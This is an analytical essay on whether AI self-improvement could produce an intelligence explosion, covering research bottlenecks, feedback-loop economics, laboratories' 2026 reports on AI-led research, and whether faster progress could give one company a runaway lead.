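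Scott Alexander thinks a feedback loop needs only a bundle of correlated abilities, not a core, as in his example of the box of steroids with a tight lid. He adds in Astral Codex Ten that people have already been through such loops. Once people were clever enough to invent writing, they could leave knowledge for one another and become cleverer in practice. Later they discovered that iodine supplements treat goitre, and the supplements also raised average IQ by a few points.

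Alexander's examples show intelligence improving itself, but they are poor examples of an explosion. Correcting an iodine deficiency helps only once, because people who already get enough iodine gain nothing from more. The examples do support Alexander's claim, which is only that an explosion is a coherent idea. Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on how much each gain contributes to the next.

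### Many parts at once, or one part that runs out

A reader asked DragonGod why an AI couldn't learn every domain by running many copies of itself in parallel. If general ability requires 3,000 modules and one AI worker needs a month to improve each, a single worker would take 250 years, but 3,000 workers would finish in a month. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, enough to assign ten to each module.

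In practice, the agents would get in one another's way. They would compete for the same chips to run experiments and duplicate work, and a change to one module may break another. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that repetition and waste will increase as developers add agents and computing power, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

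But a single core could be hard to keep improving. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI researchers that double the performance of the next generation, which then achieves only a 1.5-fold improvement. If the percentage gain keeps halving (100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on), performance never reaches five times its original level, even though each improvement helps with every task.

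According to the paper, there is a great deal of room for improvement, because language models seem to need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. This comparison doesn't show how hard that improvement would be to achieve.

So compactness and fast takeoff are less closely linked than DragonGod suggests. A single core makes a fast takeoff more likely because one discovery can have a larger effect. But thousands of agents working at once could produce a fast takeoff without a core, and diminishing returns could prevent a fast takeoff even if a core exists.

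### The work that AI doesn't speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. People spend 80 of them writing code and analysing results, and 20 choosing questions and checking the work. If AI does the coding and analysis ten times faster, that part takes 8 days. The other 20 days remain, so the whole project takes 28 days and is only about 3.6 times faster.

If p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster it does that share, then

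overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall, if AI is 10 times faster | Overall, if AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

Making the AI another ten times faster adds little to the overall speed of research while people still do a fifth of the work, but raising the AI's share from 80% to 99% adds much more. The disagreement about the nature of intelligence matters most for predicting that share. If intelligence has a single core, a system that can do 80% of research should soon manage most of the rest. If it consists of many modules, the last 20% may need abilities nobody yet knows how to train, such as judging which questions are worth asking.

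Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code then became the constraint. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, since a program can be longer without being better.

Over longer periods, the formula underestimates the overall speedup, because the share of work that AI can't accelerate can shrink. For example, AI can learn to review code.

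### When progress sustains itself

A speed-up of 3.6 times is a large one-off gain, but progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this happens. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because, as two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or that needs no humans.

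They ask instead whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in human staff or in the computing power used for training. Their basic quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Two feedback loops affect how fast it improves:

E = a + b × c

- a is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when efficiency rises by 1%, apart from any help from AI. Old ideas can lead to new ones, but the easiest ideas also get used up.
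- b is the percentage rise in AI capability when efficiency rises by 1%.
- c is the percentage rise in the rate of discovery when AI capability rises by 1%.

Progress accelerates if *E* is greater than 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if *E* is 1, and slows if *E* is less than 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that *a* on its own is well below 1, which is why steady progress has needed more and more researchers. AI adds the second loop, *b* × *c*.

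If a is 0.4, b is 2 and c is 0.2, E is 0.8. If c is 0.4 instead, E is 1.2. The difference in c looks small, but it changes the direction of the trend:

| E | First doubling of efficiency | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |

If E stayed at 1.2 forever, the doublings would become so short that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. No real machine can become infinitely efficient, so E must eventually fall. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then meets a bottleneck. For example, if the low-level programs that run calculations on chips already use half of what the chips can do, their efficiency can at most double. Or suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in training, and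 AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes slightly less than twice as efficient.

The condition does not require intelligence to have a single core. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a model with a narrow capability that helps find better algorithms and a broad capability that does other valuable work. Only the narrow capability affects whether algorithmic progress accelerates. If intelligence consists of thousands of modules, an AI system can therefore speed up AI research by improving only the modules that research uses.

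AI could advance rapidly in programming, mathematics and other fields where a program can check the answers, but slowly in the rest, which might not count as an "intelligence explosion". The gains could still spread to other fields if, for example, a system that was good only at optimising algorithms discovered a way to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

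In a rough estimate for 2026, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which includes staff and chips, have both been tripling each year. From the past relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, they infer that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. To keep up the same pace without more people or chips, those 7 points would have to roughly triple research effort by themselves, which they calculate requires an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

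The best available figure for the actual effect comes from a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the threshold. The real figure is probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated, and because experiments don't run faster when staff work faster.

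But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers. If the first 8 points made staff 1.3 times as productive and the last 8 supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the last 8 would have added about 15%. So the estimate is decent evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over the whole period, but weaker evidence about the most recent models. The METR note says that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming, and that its authors can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

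*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a roughly even chance that AI-driven software research would produce accelerating progress. This estimate is for AI that can do most of a human researcher's thinking, while the 9% is for AI that helps human researchers, so the two don't contradict each other. The paper's main evidence is that doubling research effort has usually more than doubled software performance. Cunningham and colleagues assume that performance only doubles. A small change in how much performance improves with each doubling of effort can change whether progress accelerates, and nobody has measured this improvement well.

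### What the laboratories report about themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint reports that more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, so Claude at least does large parts of it under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured has reached AL5, where the AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution alone.

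The share of the work that Claude leads, 26%, doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If that work took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If the 26% went ten times as fast, another 64% went twice as fast and the last 10% didn't change, research would be about 2.2 times as fast. Anthropic also measured the 26% from its own internal records, such as Slack messages, which outsiders can't check.

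OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have had about four times the research effort of its staff alone. But much of the agents' work was coding, troubleshooting and monitoring experiments. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, which could set its own research questions, by March 2028.

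Choosing what to study is probably the hardest part to automate. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. That suggests judgement is improving too. However, in METR's November tests, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Picking the better next step in a project people have already set up may be much easier than designing something useful from scratch.

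Staff surveys are weak evidence, because people are bad at estimating how much time AI saves them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, criticises the company's use of a survey for this reason. It also says that the report overlooks the possibility that AI research will accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. According to the bottleneck formula, research can go several times faster while people still do a fifth of it.

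METR's later investigation of Anthropic found AI abilities improving roughly twice as fast as before. This is better evidence because it measures results, but it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI doing research, since Anthropic was also adding chips, money and staff.

### A sudden lead for one project, or faster progress for all

Hanson argues against a local explosion, in which one small project overtakes the whole world within days or months. The evidence from 2026 doesn't support that scenario. The agents that speed up research run on enormous numbers of chips, and so do the experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs used 10%.

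Better algorithms may also need more chips to increase capability. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. If compute is 100 and quality is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling quality to 100 raises capability to 10,000, but doubling it again adds nothing until someone buys more chips. Real algorithms aren't this limited, but studies suggest that recent algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, a small team with a brilliant idea would need a large company's resources to use it.

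The speed of self-improvement also depends on how long each round takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay, along with the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of improving the best systems. If each round makes research 20% faster, six-month rounds make it 1.44 times as fast after a year, while one-month rounds make it 8.9 times as fast. An explosion within weeks would therefore need rounds that take days. That is hard if each round requires training a large model, but would be easier if the system could make important gains by rewriting its own software without retraining.

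Progress across the industry could speed up without secrecy, a tiny team or even a self-sustaining loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the research effort available from AI is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year. It calculates that a 600-fold increase in total research effort over ten years would produce a century's worth of technological progress. That requires effort to roughly double each year once AI matches human researchers, and it would still more than double each year if growth fell to a tenth of the current rate. However, the estimate is optimistic about how well thinking can replace laboratory work.

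Money can also drive a feedback loop, in which better AI attracts more funding and the funding pays for better AI. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post about Hanson, J Storrs Hall compared AI with aviation. Almost nobody invested in aircraft before 1910. Once people saw that they worked, money and talent came in, the results attracted more of both, and Pan American was running scheduled international flights by the end of the 1920s. AI companies already pay for chips partly with revenue from earlier models. This loop only requires products that customers want, so it could happen without AI systems that do research and even if general intelligence has no single core.

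The two claims are separate, but faster progress for everyone would still affect how far ahead the leader is. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its closest rival. At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, it leads by 7 points. If AI doubles the speed of research at both companies, a six-month lead becomes 14 points. The leader could also lengthen its six-month lead if it kept its best model for its own researchers and sold only weaker ones. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power. The company most likely to gain a runaway lead is therefore one that is already ahead and has more chips than most countries.
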